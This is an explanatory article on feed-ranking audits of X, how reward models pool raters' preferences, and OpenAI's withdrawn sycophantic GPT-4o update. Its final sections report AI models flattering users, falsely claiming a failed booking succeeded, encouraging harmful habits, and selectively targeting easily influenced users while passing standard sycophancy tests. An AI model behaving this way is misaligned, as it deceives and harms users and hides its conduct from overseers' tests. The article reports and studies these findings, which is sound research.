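The improvement comes almost entirely from dropping tweets by the reader's political opponents and tweets that attack the reader's own side. Tweets that attack the other side remain about as common as before. A feed that follows stated preferences could therefore leave people hearing even more from people who already agree with them. The researchers found no significant difference between the stated-preference feed and Twitter's in how readers felt about either side.

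Agan and colleagues had found the opposite on Facebook, where ranking by stated preference reduced the share of posts from people of the user's own race or religion. Milli and colleagues suggest that political loyalty may be different because it is partly deliberate. If so, asking people to stop and think won't remove it, because they favour their own side on reflection too.

The tie-breaking variant avoids most of this drawback. Users said yes to nearly two-thirds of the tweets, which means many users must have approved of more than the ten that would fit. The rule can then choose the less hostile ones without showing anyone a tweet they rated lower. It greatly reduces hostile content without increasing users' exposure to their own side. But the aim of reducing hostility came from the researchers, not from the users' answers.

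Twenty tweets is a small pool from which to draw conclusions. People might welcome civil posts from the other side if there were some to choose from. The participants were also younger than Twitter users in a large national survey from 2020, and more of them were Democrats (56% compared with 43%). The chronological feed reflects past ranking as well as users' own choices, because people often follow accounts they first saw in a ranked feed.

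### Nineteen values

The second audit uses data from autumn 2024 and a more general kind of stated preference. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, asked 715 American users what they value in life rather than which posts they wanted. They used the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of 19 basic values, which fall into four groups:

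- *Self-transcendence* includes caring, dependability and the preservation of nature.
- *Conservation* includes tradition, rule conformity and societal security.
- *Openness to change* includes independent thought and stimulation.
- *Self-enhancement* includes achievement and dominance.

A browser extension collected each user's For You feed, which X ranks, and their Following feed, which contains posts from accounts they chose to follow. A language model then labelled the values each post expressed. The researchers had trained it on human judgements and designed it to account for differences in how people read the same post.

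Any post from a followed account could also appear in For You. If posts that express tradition appear there more often than other posts from followed accounts, the ranking *amplifies* tradition. The comparison includes only followed accounts, which avoids a complication of the first audit, where many of the ranked tweets came from people the user didn't follow. The researchers found that X amplified conservation values most and openness to change somewhat. It demoted self-enhancement and, more strongly, self-transcendence.

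To compare this with what users value, they calculated a Spearman correlation, which measures how well two rankings agree. It is 1 if the order is the same, −1 if one is the reverse of the other and about 0 if they are unrelated. For example, a user who ranks caring first, then preserving nature, then tradition, then rule conformity would have a correlation of −1 on these four values, because X amplified them in the opposite order.

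Across all 19 values, users' own rankings had an average correlation of 0.302 with how often each value appeared in posts from accounts they followed, and −0.150 with how much X amplified each value. People thus tend to follow accounts that share their values, but X's ranking then selects from those accounts' posts in a way that slightly disfavors those values.

The correlation with amplification differed by party, which the average does not show. It was −0.229 for Democrats and −0.041 for Republicans, and a replication found −0.199 and 0.037, respectively. There is therefore good evidence of misalignment for Democrats and almost none for Republicans. Users of both parties believed that X's amplification matched their own values more closely than it did.

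An average correlation of −0.150 is weak, and it may not describe personalisation. Epstein and colleagues describe estimating one amplification figure for each value from all the users' feeds together. If their correlations use those figures, as their description suggests, they show that X's overall amplification goes against what a typical user values, but not that X selects posts for each person that conflict with that person's own values.

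People may also value something without wanting to read about it. A nurse may value caring above everything else but open X for the football. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) partly addresses this problem by having users choose which values they wanted in their feeds. The order their choices produced was uncorrelated with X's. The first audit asked people about specific tweets just after they had read them, which is a more direct way to find out what they want from a feed.

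### How one angry reply can outweigh many likes

People may follow accounts they agree with, yet a system that learns from their behaviour leans the other way. To investigate why, Epstein and colleagues correlated the values participants had stated with the values in the posts they engaged with in the 24 hours after installing the extension.

| | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Likes | 0.254 | 0.222 |
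| Reposts | 0.408 | 0.284 |
| Replies | −0.070 | 0.056 |

Likes and reposts follow people's values fairly well, but replies don't, because people reply to argue as well as to agree. Replies made up only 6.8% of these actions, but according to code that Twitter published in 2023, the ranking gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like.

Suppose Daniel uses X as well, and simplify the ranking to these two actions:

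score = 1 × P(like) + 27 × P(reply)

Daniel likes one in five posts by a baker he follows and never answers them. He never likes the posts of a politician whom his cousin keeps reposting, but he angrily answers one in fifty. The two posts score

baker: 1 × 0.20 + 27 × 0 = 0.20

politician: 1 × 0 + 27 × 0.02 = 0.54

Daniel is ten times as likely to like the baker's post as he is to reply to the politician's, yet the politician's post scores much higher. The formula doesn't account for whether a reply is friendly. If he replies to provocative posts a few times and the predicted chance of a reply rises to 4%, the score of the politician's post doubles to 1.08.

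Across all participants, 6.8% of actions were replies. If every other action counted as one like, replies would carry about two-thirds of the total weight (6.8 × 27 = 184 of the 277 points from every 100 actions), so a small minority of actions could determine much of the feed.

This would be a form of lock-in if it continued, since each angry reply would bring more posts that invite another. Epstein and colleagues call it a flywheel and say that future work must test it causally. They observed each feed at only one point in time, so they did not observe the cycle itself. The engagement data are also limited to 961 actions by 149 people, of which 6.8%, or about 65, were replies. The figure of −0.070 for Democrats must be based on even fewer.

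Stanford HAI, which helped fund the research, gives the most misleading version of the finding in its article *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026). It reports that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. The table above shows otherwise, because likes and reposts make up the great majority of engagement and go mainly to posts that match people's values.

A second possible explanation is other people's behaviour. Epstein and colleagues found that the values in posts with many likes, reposts and replies across the whole platform were closer to Republicans' values than to Democrats'. If X uses this pooled feedback to predict what Daniel will do, it could show him posts he dislikes even if he never replies to them. Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi (2023), in *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter’s recommender systems*, had already found that a tweet's amplification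 depended on the rates at which people liked and replied to it.

An experiment with artificial users gives this explanation some support. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) ran 1,120 accounts on X in November 2024, each controlled by a language model playing one of 14 personas. The For You feed contained more toxic, polarising and right-leaning posts than the Following feed, and it amplified right-leaning posts for both left-leaning and right-leaning personas. The accounts could like posts, follow authors and read replies, but they never wrote replies, so the political tilt can't depend entirely on a user's own angry replies. X may still have treated reading replies as a sign of interest. The experiment is only indirect evidence about the mismatch measured in the second audit, because toxicity and political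 leaning are not the same as Schwartz's values.

### X's former head of product replies

Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, responded to the second audit in a post quoted in 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). He says X no longer favours replies as it once did. By his account, the part of the system that predicts replies had been the largest source of "ragebait", and the company knew that angry replies were bringing people more of it. The month before his post, X multiplied the predicted-reply score by 15 when a post came from a friend, which Bier says cut ragebait by an order of magnitude.

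His reply supports the researchers' account of how the feed used to work. The claim that someone inside the company had seen the same loop is better evidence for that account than 65 replies. The claim of a tenfold reduction is harder to assess because neither audit covers the feed after the change and the quoted post includes no data.

The change could plausibly help without removing the cause. With the 2023 weights, a reply to a friend's post would count for 27 × 15 = 405 points. If there is a 0.2% chance that Daniel replies to his sister's holiday photo, the photo gets 0.81 points and ranks above the politician's post, which gets 0.54. But Daniel's angry replies to the politician would still count as much as before, and angry replies to friends would count for more.

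### What people think they ought to say

A more basic objection to both audits is that people may say they want calm, high-minded posts because they think they should, and may really prefer what they click on. Researchers call this *social desirability bias*. Daniel did something similar when he ticked world news, and this bias is one reason economists have long trusted choices over surveys.

The first audit gives some evidence against a strong form of the objection. People who only wanted to look good would presumably reject tweets that attack their opponents. These users didn't, which is why the feed built from their answers kept so many of those tweets. A milder bias could still have influenced the results, for example by making people slightly too ready to reject tweets that had made them angry.

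Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, tried to reduce the bias by asking people to design a feed for somebody else. They first had young Americans scroll through eight news posts for one minute, reacting naturally, and then divide ten coins among eight similar posts according to how much they wanted to see such posts in an ideal feed. The researchers interviewed 20 people, aged 19 to 24, who had engaged with low-quality news but given that kind of post at most one coin. They excluded those who showed no gap.

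Each of the 20 participants picked one of three invented people: a liberal activist, an undecided "free thinker" or a young conservative. They then chose and ordered posts for that person from a set of 15. The researchers compared these feeds with one that ranked the same posts by total engagement. The participants' feeds resembled the engagement feed less than randomly ordered feeds did, and had more reliable sources near the top. They mixed left and right about as much as the engagement feed, so the study showed no sign of the narrowing that Milli and colleagues found. But Kim and colleagues had chosen the 15 posts to include both sides, and people may choose differently for an invented person than for themselves. Six of the 20 also called themselves independents, who may be more willing than partisans to hear from both sides.

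The persona makes it less embarrassing to admit to a taste for junk, but it also means that participants are choosing for someone else. Kim and colleagues wanted judgements about what *should* guide a feed, and people may be at their most high-minded when they choose for others. Daniel might well pick world news for a stranger and still watch street fights himself. The participants also did the task on a video call with a researcher, who had asked them to name the values the feed should serve before they chose any posts. The study shows that these young people's idea of a good feed differs from a ranking by engagement even when they aren't revealing their own habits, but it can't show that they would want to use such a feed themselves.

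People can also be sincere when they say what they ought to want. A man who says he ought to go to bed earlier may be repeating his doctor's advice or stating a goal of his own, and a survey answer looks the same in both cases. 404 Media also quotes Epstein speculating that many people do care about seeing diverse content, although he says he has no data on this and worries about "value echo chambers" if feeds simply follow stated values. Neither audit followed people long enough to find out whether they would stand by their answers or whether the feed had changed their political attitudes. A separate experiment, summarised by Nature Asia (2026), did measure the feed's effect on political attitudes.

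## Pooling many raters into one reward model

A chat assistant's reward model usually learns from the choices of many raters, whereas the audits of X asked users about their own feeds. The model's input is a prompt and a response, with nothing about who made the choice or why. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects the choices but is missing from the input, such as the rater's income, the day of the week or the instructions the rater was following.

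In their example, a company builds a chatbot for college applicants and asks its customers which responses they find helpful. Most of the customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. This slightly improves the chatbot for most users but seriously harms the students who need the grant to afford college.

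### Three recipes

Suppose people ask an assistant for a dinner recipe, and 60% of them eat meat. The meat eaters value a beef stew at 1 and a mushroom curry at 0.9. The vegetarians value the stew at 0 and the curry at 1. When the developers ask people to choose between the two, everyone picks the recipe they value more. The stew gets 60% of the votes, so the reward model gives it the higher score. But the stew is worth only 0.60 on average, and the curry is worth 0.94. The meat eaters like the curry almost as much as the stew, but their votes don't show that.

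Now the developers add a lentil salad, which the meat eaters value at 0 and the vegetarians at 0.5. The table shows what share of people choose each recipe over each of the others. A recipe's *Borda score* is the sum of its row.

| | Over stew | Over curry | Over salad | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stew | | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Curry | 0.4 | | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Salad | 0.4 | 0 | | 0.4 |

The curry now wins, although nobody has changed their mind about it or the stew. Everybody prefers the curry to the salad, but the vegetarians prefer the salad to the stew. The result also depends on how often each recipe comes up. If the developers draw both recipes in a pair at random and the salad makes up less than a fifth of the draws, the stew wins again.

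### Why the scores follow the Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a reward model fitted with the Bradley-Terry formula ranks responses by their Borda scores. They assume that data is unlimited, that every pair is compared equally often, and that the model can give any response any score.

The proof uses the fact that the training penalty is lowest when every response's predicted wins equal its actual wins. If the two totals differ for a response, changing its score will still reduce the penalty. With the three recipes, the totals match when the curry scores 0.31 more than the stew and the salad scores 1.24 less. The model then predicts that 42% of people choose the stew over the curry and 78% choose it over the salad. The true figure is 60% both times, which gives the same total of 1.2. The totals also match for the other two recipes, even though the model's prediction is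 wrong for every pair. Since a higher score means more predicted wins against the same rivals, the scores must come out in the same order as the totals.

You can also calculate a Borda score by counting how many of the other responses each person likes less, and averaging over people. Meat eaters rank the curry above one other recipe and vegetarians rank it above two, so its score is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4. It makes no difference whether the meat eaters value the curry at 0.9 or at 0.1. The following population would vote in exactly the same way as the original one:

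| | Meat eaters (60%) | Vegetarians (40%) | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stew | 1 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Curry | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.38 |
| Salad | 0 | 0.1 | 0.04 |

The reward model again ranks the curry first, but here the stew has the highest average value, and a majority prefers it to each of the others. A better way of counting wouldn't help, because the votes are the same in both populations. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if people always pick what they value more, no method that learns only from anonymous comparisons can always rank the options correctly by average value.

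Pooling does recover that order when raters' disagreements are the same kind of random variation for every response, but it can fail when a particular response divides people, as the stew does. Ignoring the strength of people's preferences also has an advantage, since a rule that gave it full weight would favour whoever had the most extreme views. But a Borda count gives people a reason to lie. If the meat eaters claimed to prefer the salad to the curry, the curry's score would fall to 0.8, the salad's would rise to 1.0, and the stew would win.

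Pooling raters' feedback is only partly like voting. The survey *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) cites Dai and Fleisig's observation that an election has separate candidates, whereas an assistant can give a vast range of related responses and changes while its developers are still collecting data.

### How much pooling can lose

Real people don't always choose the response they value more, and their inconsistency helps show how strong their preferences are. A meat eater who only slightly prefers the stew will often pick the curry, but a vegetarian will almost never pick the stew. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) assume that each person's choices follow their own Bradley-Terry formula, in which the gap between the scores of x and y is β(u(x) − u(y)). Here u(x) is how much that person values response x, from 0 to 1, and β measures how reliably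 people pick what they value more. The researchers suggest a β of about 4.6, which means a person would pick a worthless response over a perfect one 1% of the time. With the original stew and curry, 61% of the meat eaters and 1% of the vegetarians would then pick the stew. The stew would get 37% of the votes, so the curry would win, as it should.

This information isn't always enough. Gölz and colleagues define the *distortion* of a method as the best achievable average value divided by the average value the method achieves, in the worst case over all populations. (For the first population above, serving everyone stew gives a ratio of 0.94/0.60, or about 1.6.) They consider a single prompt and assume independently drawn users, an unlimited number of comparisons, and pairs in which each response is an independent random draw. Their bounds use the quantity

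D = (β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

which is 2.34 when β is 4.6.

They compare *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), the usual training with a reward model, with *Nash learning from human feedback* (NLHF). NLHF doesn't use the reward model's scores and looks for a mix of responses that no other mix would beat in a vote.

| | Distortion | At β = 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, if each person votes once and there are many responses | at least D | at least 2.34 |
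| NLHF | D | 2.34 |
| RLHF, free to choose any response | more than D, at most D² | between 2.34 and 5.5 |

So NLHF always achieves at least 43% of the best possible average value, whereas the guarantee for RLHF is only 18%.

An example shows why no method can guarantee less distortion than D. In it, 2.3% of people value one special response at 1 and every other response at 0. Everyone else values the special response at 0 and the others at 0.01. With β at 4.6, the minority's strong preference offsets the majority's weak one, so every comparison splits evenly. The special response is worth 2.34 times as much on average as any other, but even infinitely many votes wouldn't show which one it is. Several votes from each person might, but neither RLHF nor NLHF would use that information.

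RLHF can do much worse when developers keep the trained assistant close to the original model, as they usually do. The reward model is then most accurate on the responses that raters compared most often. If the original model rarely gives those responses, the assistant has to choose among others, which the reward model may have ranked badly. Gölz and colleagues construct cases in which the distortion grows exponentially with β. If the two responses in a pair aren't independent draws, the distortion has no upper limit.

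These are worst cases, with populations designed to make pooling perform badly. The exponential result also requires raters to compare responses very unlike the ones the original model tends to give. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the compared responses come from the original model, which is closer to how a developer would naturally collect them. Their bounds show that pooling could lose a great deal, but they don't measure how much any existing assistant has lost.

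### Scores that show disagreement

As a remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that predicts a distribution of scores for each response. One version predicts a mean and a variance, and the variance is large where raters disagree for reasons that aren't in the model's input. Developers can examine those responses by hand. They can also make the assistant cautious by ranking responses on a pessimistic estimate, such as the first percentile of the predicted scores.

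The researchers tested this in 2023 on a dataset from Anthropic. Half of the choices came from raters looking for the more helpful response, and half from raters looking for the more harmless one. The reward models received no information about which goal each rater had. In the mean-and-variance model, differences between responses explained 89% of the predicted variation in scores after training on only the helpfulness choices, and 77% after training on only the harmlessness choices. After training on both, the figure fell to 53%, which showed that the model had detected missing information.

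They then tested the reward models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. An ordinary model trained on the combined data scored the harmful response above the safe one for 25% of the prompts. The best cautious model did so for 13%, and was nearly as good at recognising helpful responses (66% compared with 68%). Without the caution, the new models did worse than the ordinary one, at 31% and 32%. They tested only the reward models and didn't train an assistant with them.

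Caution of this kind can protect people from responses that some of them would hate, but it doesn't help the assistant identify those people. The method also learns from anonymous votes, so it couldn't distinguish the two dinner populations either.

### A reward model for each person

If the assistant knew who ate meat, it could serve stew to the meat eaters and curry to the vegetarians, and everyone in the first population would get a dinner worth 1. Several methods try to infer this kind of preference from a few of a person's choices.

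*SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) describes *variational preference learning* as condensing several of a person's past choices into a short list of numbers, with an estimate of how uncertain those numbers are. The reward model takes this list as an extra input when it scores a response. A later variant, *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), gives the list less influence when the person's choices are weak evidence of what they prefer.

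*Low-rank* models such as LoRe, which Bose and colleagues introduced in 2025, assume that everyone's taste is a blend of the same few ingredients:

score for a person = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w_K s_K

All users share the scoring functions s₁ to s_K. One might reward short recipes and another meaty ones, although in practice the functions don't come with such clear labels. Only the weights w₁ to w_K differ between users, so if K is 8, the model has to learn only eight numbers about a new user.

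The idea is attractive, but a recent test is discouraging. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, split each person's weights into a part that everyone shares and a personal deviation, so that they could measure what the deviation adds. They used choices by 200 people from a dataset called Community Alignment, with a median of 225 pairs per person. An existing reward model correctly predicted 64% of the choices they had held back for testing. Their own model predicted 67%, but removing the personal deviations made no measurable difference. LoRe predicted 61%, after fitting its training data almost perfectly, which suggests that it had memorised people's choices without learning their tastes. (LoRe's published results are better, but Eldagla and colleagues report, from correspondence with its authors, that a bug in the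 released code had affected them.)

New users didn't benefit either. When the researchers fitted personal weights to only five of a new user's choices, the predictions were about one percentage point worse than with the shared weights alone. With more data the difference disappeared. Personal weights also gave no reliable gain on a second dataset, PRISM.

The method can find personal preferences when they are strong enough. For artificial users with planted tastes, a user's own weights were 40 percentage points more accurate than a different user's. Adding an artificial preference to the PRISM data raised accuracy from 54% to 83%. But in both cases, the model's internal description of a response could express the planted preference. That description came from an existing reward model that scores a response the same way for every user, and it may have lost some of what real people disagree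 about. The result is therefore good evidence against this way of personalising a reward model, but much weaker evidence that people want the same things.

A more practical difficulty is that these methods need labelled choices from the person they serve. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) compares six of them with a method that uses only a profile of the user, but this comparison was possible on only one of the paper's three families of data. In the other two, each prompt belonged to a different person who had a history but no labelled choices.

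It may be enough to know which groups a person belongs to. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) gives a method that achieves the distortion D for every group on a list at once, even if the groups overlap and each person votes only once. If nearly all members of a group share a favourite response, and the assistant is free to give it, the group's distortion approaches 1, which means no loss. The researchers tested the method by simulating one vote per person from people's ratings of four coffees. For the worst-off group, the best single coffee or mix of coffees was worth 1.08 times as much as the method's choice, compared with 1.28 times for NLHF. But developers have to name the groups in advance, and the assistant needs data on who belongs to them. If the groups have nothing to do with taste, the method can't guarantee anything better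 than D.

### Learning from other people's regret

For some questions, other people's experience is the best evidence available. Daniel can't live the same year both with and without street fights, but some people have given them up and others have carried on. *So, Tell Me What Users Want, What They Really, Really Want!* (Lyngs, Binns and colleagues, 2018) presents a version of this idea in a fictional dialogue. The executives of Gamaface, a company whose product suggests what people should do next, want to optimise something better than engagement. Harald, a user researcher, wants to ask people to look back on what they did and to minimise their regret. Nichola, the ethicist, would rather learn from similar users with more life experience. Gamaface would ask those users what they engaged with, whether it was what they most wanted to do at the time, and whether they regretted it later, then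 use their answers to set the defaults for younger users.

Lyngs and colleagues don't endorse Nichola's plan and offer no data on how well it would work. The plan's weak points are the words "similar" and "experienced" and its reliance on regret.

Ana and Ben watch similar things to Daniel, but the app doesn't know whether either of them has to get up at six, and it still counts Carla, the cooking fan, as his opposite. Matching people by their goals would work better, but the app would have to know Daniel's goals already. If it averages over everyone who watches what he watches, hidden context is a problem again. If 30% of them regret their late nights, that could mean that each has a 30% chance of a bad morning, or that three in ten are losing sleep they badly need while the rest are happy.

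Relying on experienced users can also mislead, because the people with the most experience of something are often the ones who liked it. Suppose 100 people start watching street fights. Sixty regret it within a month and stop. Of the 40 who continue, four regret it after a year. A company that asked only those 40 would find that 10% regretted it, although 64% of the original 100 did.

Regret also has to be compared with how people would have felt about the alternative. Nichola herself points out that people might have regretted the alternative even more, and that those who regret nothing may not appreciate what they missed. Daniel could regret an hour of watching street fights and then regret an hour of cooking videos about as much.

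A company could overcome some of these problems with an experiment. It could randomly choose half of its willing users and suggest that they stop at eleven, then ask both halves about their evening the next day and again a month later, including anyone who had since left. If far fewer people in the half that got the suggestion had regrets, Daniel would have a good reason to try it. The experiment would work best for effects that most people share, such as tiredness, and worst for slow changes of taste, which also change what people regret.

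Randy, the libertarian at Gamaface, objects that it is disrespectful to override what someone wants now in favor of an inferred ideal. That is a good argument against setting Daniel's defaults without telling him, but not against telling him what other people found. Lyngs and colleagues suggest letting users choose how a system infers their preferences, which would let Randy continue watching cat videos.

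### Norms instead of preferences

All these methods treat people's preferences as the target. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that preferences are only evidence of people's values and reasons, and that an AI system should instead follow norms suited to its role. On their view, a general assistant should meet the standards of a good assistant.

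Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that much of RLHF already works this way, whatever its developers call it. Raters mostly judge things like which response is more helpful or less harmful. They are judging how good a response is *of its kind*, which a rater can do even for a recipe she would never cook. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also doubt that preferences are stable enough to serve as a target. Informed preferences account for changes that come from learning new facts, but people's preferences also change as they drift, take up new ways of life or adapt to bad circumstances. In those cases, neither the old preferences nor the new ones are simply better informed.

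A norm can work in cases where pooled votes fail. A good college adviser mentions the Pell Grant to students who may qualify, no matter how many others find it boring. According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, a good assistant doesn't assume it knows for certain what a person wants. When somebody asks for a dinner recipe, it could ask whether they eat meat, which would be quicker than inferring it from 225 pairs of responses.

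Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the people affected by a widely used system to negotiate the norms it follows. They imagine a survey in which most users say they would enjoy a model that can write copyrighted stories. Under pooling, that would count as a reason to build one, whereas a negotiated standard might give copyright holders a veto. Similarly, if most raters don't notice a certain kind of discrimination, it may be better to ask the people it harms than to average everyone's ratings.

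One objection is that people may not agree on norms. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that a system could follow norms that people *would* agree on, and that people can use different systems where those systems hardly affect anyone else. They also expect that agreeing on norms will be easier than agreeing on how to weigh everyone's preferences against each other. This is plausible for basic safety rules. But someone has to work out what people would agree on, and a company that does this for its own product has a strong incentive to conclude that they would agree to the product.

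Norms don't remove the need to combine judgements. Raters can disagree about whether a response is harmful, and a single reward model fitted to their answers will still rank responses by Borda count. The Anthropic data contained two sensible norms, and mixing them produced a reward model that often preferred the harmful response. Norms also change, and *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) notes that RLHF follows judgements as they stood when developers collected them.

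Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that an assistant still has to learn what each user prefers, but they separate this from learning how to treat that user. A norm could stop Daniel's app from using cliffhangers to keep him up, but the app would still have to find out whether he prefers cooking shows or football.

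## The GPT-4o update trained on thumbs-up ratings

ChatGPT, OpenAI's chat assistant, lets users rate each reply with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. In April 2025, OpenAI used these ratings as an additional reward signal when it trained an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The updated assistant was so sycophantic that OpenAI withdrew it within days. It agreed with users and flattered them at the expense of accuracy or their interests. OpenAI then published two accounts of what went wrong.

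### From launch to rollback

OpenAI rolled out the update from Thursday 24 April to Friday, when ChatGPT had some 500 million weekly users. By Sunday it could see something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

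OpenAI trains its models using a score that combines several weighted reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update made several changes, including adding the new signal from user ratings, changing how the model used its memory of users, and using fresher data.

Before the launch, OpenAI ran the new model on fixed sets of test questions, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small number of users and comparing their ratings, their choices between pairs of responses and how much they used the product. These users seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. The company had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while, but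 none of its pre-launch tests measured it. OpenAI launched the update because the test results were good, despite a few people's unease, and now says this was the wrong call.

The A/B test was a poor check on this fault because it relied partly on the same rating buttons as the training. If people tend to give a thumbs up to replies that agree with them, a model trained to earn thumbs up will also do well in a test that counts them. The testers had no better data, but their judgement didn't depend on whether users had enjoyed the conversation.

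### What OpenAI knew and what it suspected

OpenAI knows first-hand what it changed, what its tests showed and why it launched the update, but it is much less certain what caused the sycophancy. Its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. Three days later, OpenAI gave a more complicated explanation, which it called an early assessment. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together they may have made the model sycophantic. OpenAI believes that the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings probably amplified the shift. It had also seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence that this was widespread.

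Training the same update without the ratings and comparing the two models would test this explanation directly, but neither account reports such a comparison or gives the weights of the signals. The first account also describes learning from thumbs up and thumbs down as normal practice, and OpenAI doesn't explain how the additional signal differed from what it had done before. The ratings are therefore a plausible cause, but nobody outside the company can tell how much they contributed to the sycophancy.

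It is easy to see how changes that look harmless separately could do damage together. Suppose Daniel tells the assistant that he shouted at his sister because she said he watches too many videos, and asks whether he overreacted. A candid reply says that he did and suggests calling her. An agreeable reply says that she should respect his free time. Here are some invented scores:

| | Primary signal | User ratings |
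|---|---|---|
| Candid reply | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Agreeable reply | 0.6 | 0.9 |

If user ratings make up 20% of the total, the candid reply wins by 0.74 to 0.66. Suppose another change moves a further 20% of the weight from the primary signal to something that favours agreeable replies as strongly as user ratings do. With both changes, the agreeable reply wins by 0.72 to 0.68, and training pushes the model towards it. Either change alone leaves the candid reply ahead, so a company that tested them separately would not have seen the reversal.

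### Why a rating given at once rewards agreement

When Daniel presses the button, he knows how the reply made him feel, but he doesn't know whether his sister will be speaking to him next week. To rate how useful the advice was, he has to predict what will happen when he follows it, and the advice has just influenced his prediction.

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) expresses this problem mathematically. *Foresight value* is the utility a person expects, given what they believe at the end of the conversation. *Hindsight value* is the expected utility under a model of the world that doesn't depend on what the assistant said. An assistant can raise foresight value by improving the person's prospects or just by making the person more optimistic, and training on immediate ratings rewards both.

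One of their test cases is a customer who wants a television with 8K resolution. Buying a suitable set at the lowest available price is worth 1 to her, buying an unsuitable one is worth −1, and buying nothing is worth 0. Suppose none of the sets in the shop has 8K. If the chatbot tells her so, she buys nothing and gets 0. If it falsely claims that one of them does, and she is 95% sure that this is true and that the price is the best available, she expects

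0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−1) = 0.90

When she gives her rating, the false claim is therefore worth 0.90 more to her than the truth, but once the television arrives, it is worth 1 less.

The customer will at least find out, but Daniel may never learn that his sister would have forgiven him if he had called that evening. He also enjoys hearing that he was right, whatever happens afterwards. A paid rater comparing two replies has less reason than a user like Daniel to prefer the flattering one, because the quarrel is a stranger's.

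### Learning which users to flatter

Several months before the GPT-4o update, a laboratory experiment had shown how much training on user ratings could change a model's behavior. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started with a small open model that its developer had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and gave its replies a thumbs up or a thumbs down. The researchers trained the model on these ratings, collected new conversations with the updated model, and repeated the cycle.

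The model's behaviour got worse within a few rounds. In one setting, users asked it to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed and users couldn't see the failure. Because users disliked hearing about errors, the model learned to say the booking had succeeded. In conversations about personal problems, it learned to encourage harmful habits when this earned approval.

In that first version of the experiment, every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour. To make the conversations about personal problems more realistic, the researchers then had only some users reward it, and gave those users background descriptions hinting that they were easily influenced. Even when these users made up just 2% of the total, the model learned to recognise them and treat them differently, while giving everyone else sensible advice. The same thing happened when the descriptions set these users apart in a way that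 didn't suggest they were gullible.

Some arithmetic shows why training leads there. Take 100 users, of whom 98 reward candour and two reward agreement, and count a thumbs up as 1 and a thumbs down as −1:

| How the model behaves | From the 98 | From the two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeable with everyone | −98 | 2 | −96 |
| Candid with everyone | 98 | −2 | 96 |
| Agreeable only with the two | 98 | 2 | 100 |

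If the model could not tell users apart, the majority's ratings would keep it candid with everyone. This would protect the minority, although the same lack of information can hide a minority's needs when raters are pooled. But a conversation contains many clues about the user, so a model that learns from users' ratings can fit its behaviour to the person who will rate it.

Such targeting is hard to detect. At 2%, the trained model scored about the same as the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, because those tests rarely contained the cues that set off the behaviour. The remedies were also unreliable. When Williams and colleagues mixed in ordinary safety training, scores on the standard tests improved but the harmful behaviour hardly declined. Using another model to remove bad conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking task the trained model stopped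 falsely claiming success and began talking users out of booking.

The researchers set up the experiment's simulated users so that harmful replies would earn approval. The experiment therefore shows the effect of training on such ratings, but it doesn't show how often real people give them. The 2% is an assumption, though 2% of ChatGPT's weekly users in April 2025 would have been ten million people. OpenAI's accounts don't mention any targeting of this kind, and people noticed the April update because its sycophancy was so general.

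### Advice that people liked

Experiments suggest that real people do reward agreement, at least when the alternative is blame. Cheng, Lee and colleagues reported two such experiments, with 1,604 participants, in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025). The journal version (2026) added a third, bringing the total to 2,405 participants.

The researchers first measured how often 11 chat models endorsed what a user had done. On average, the models did so 49% more often than people did. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, using only posts where the community had answered yes. The models sided with the poster in 51% of these cases. The version of GPT-4o they tested was from November 2024, so the problem existed before the April update.

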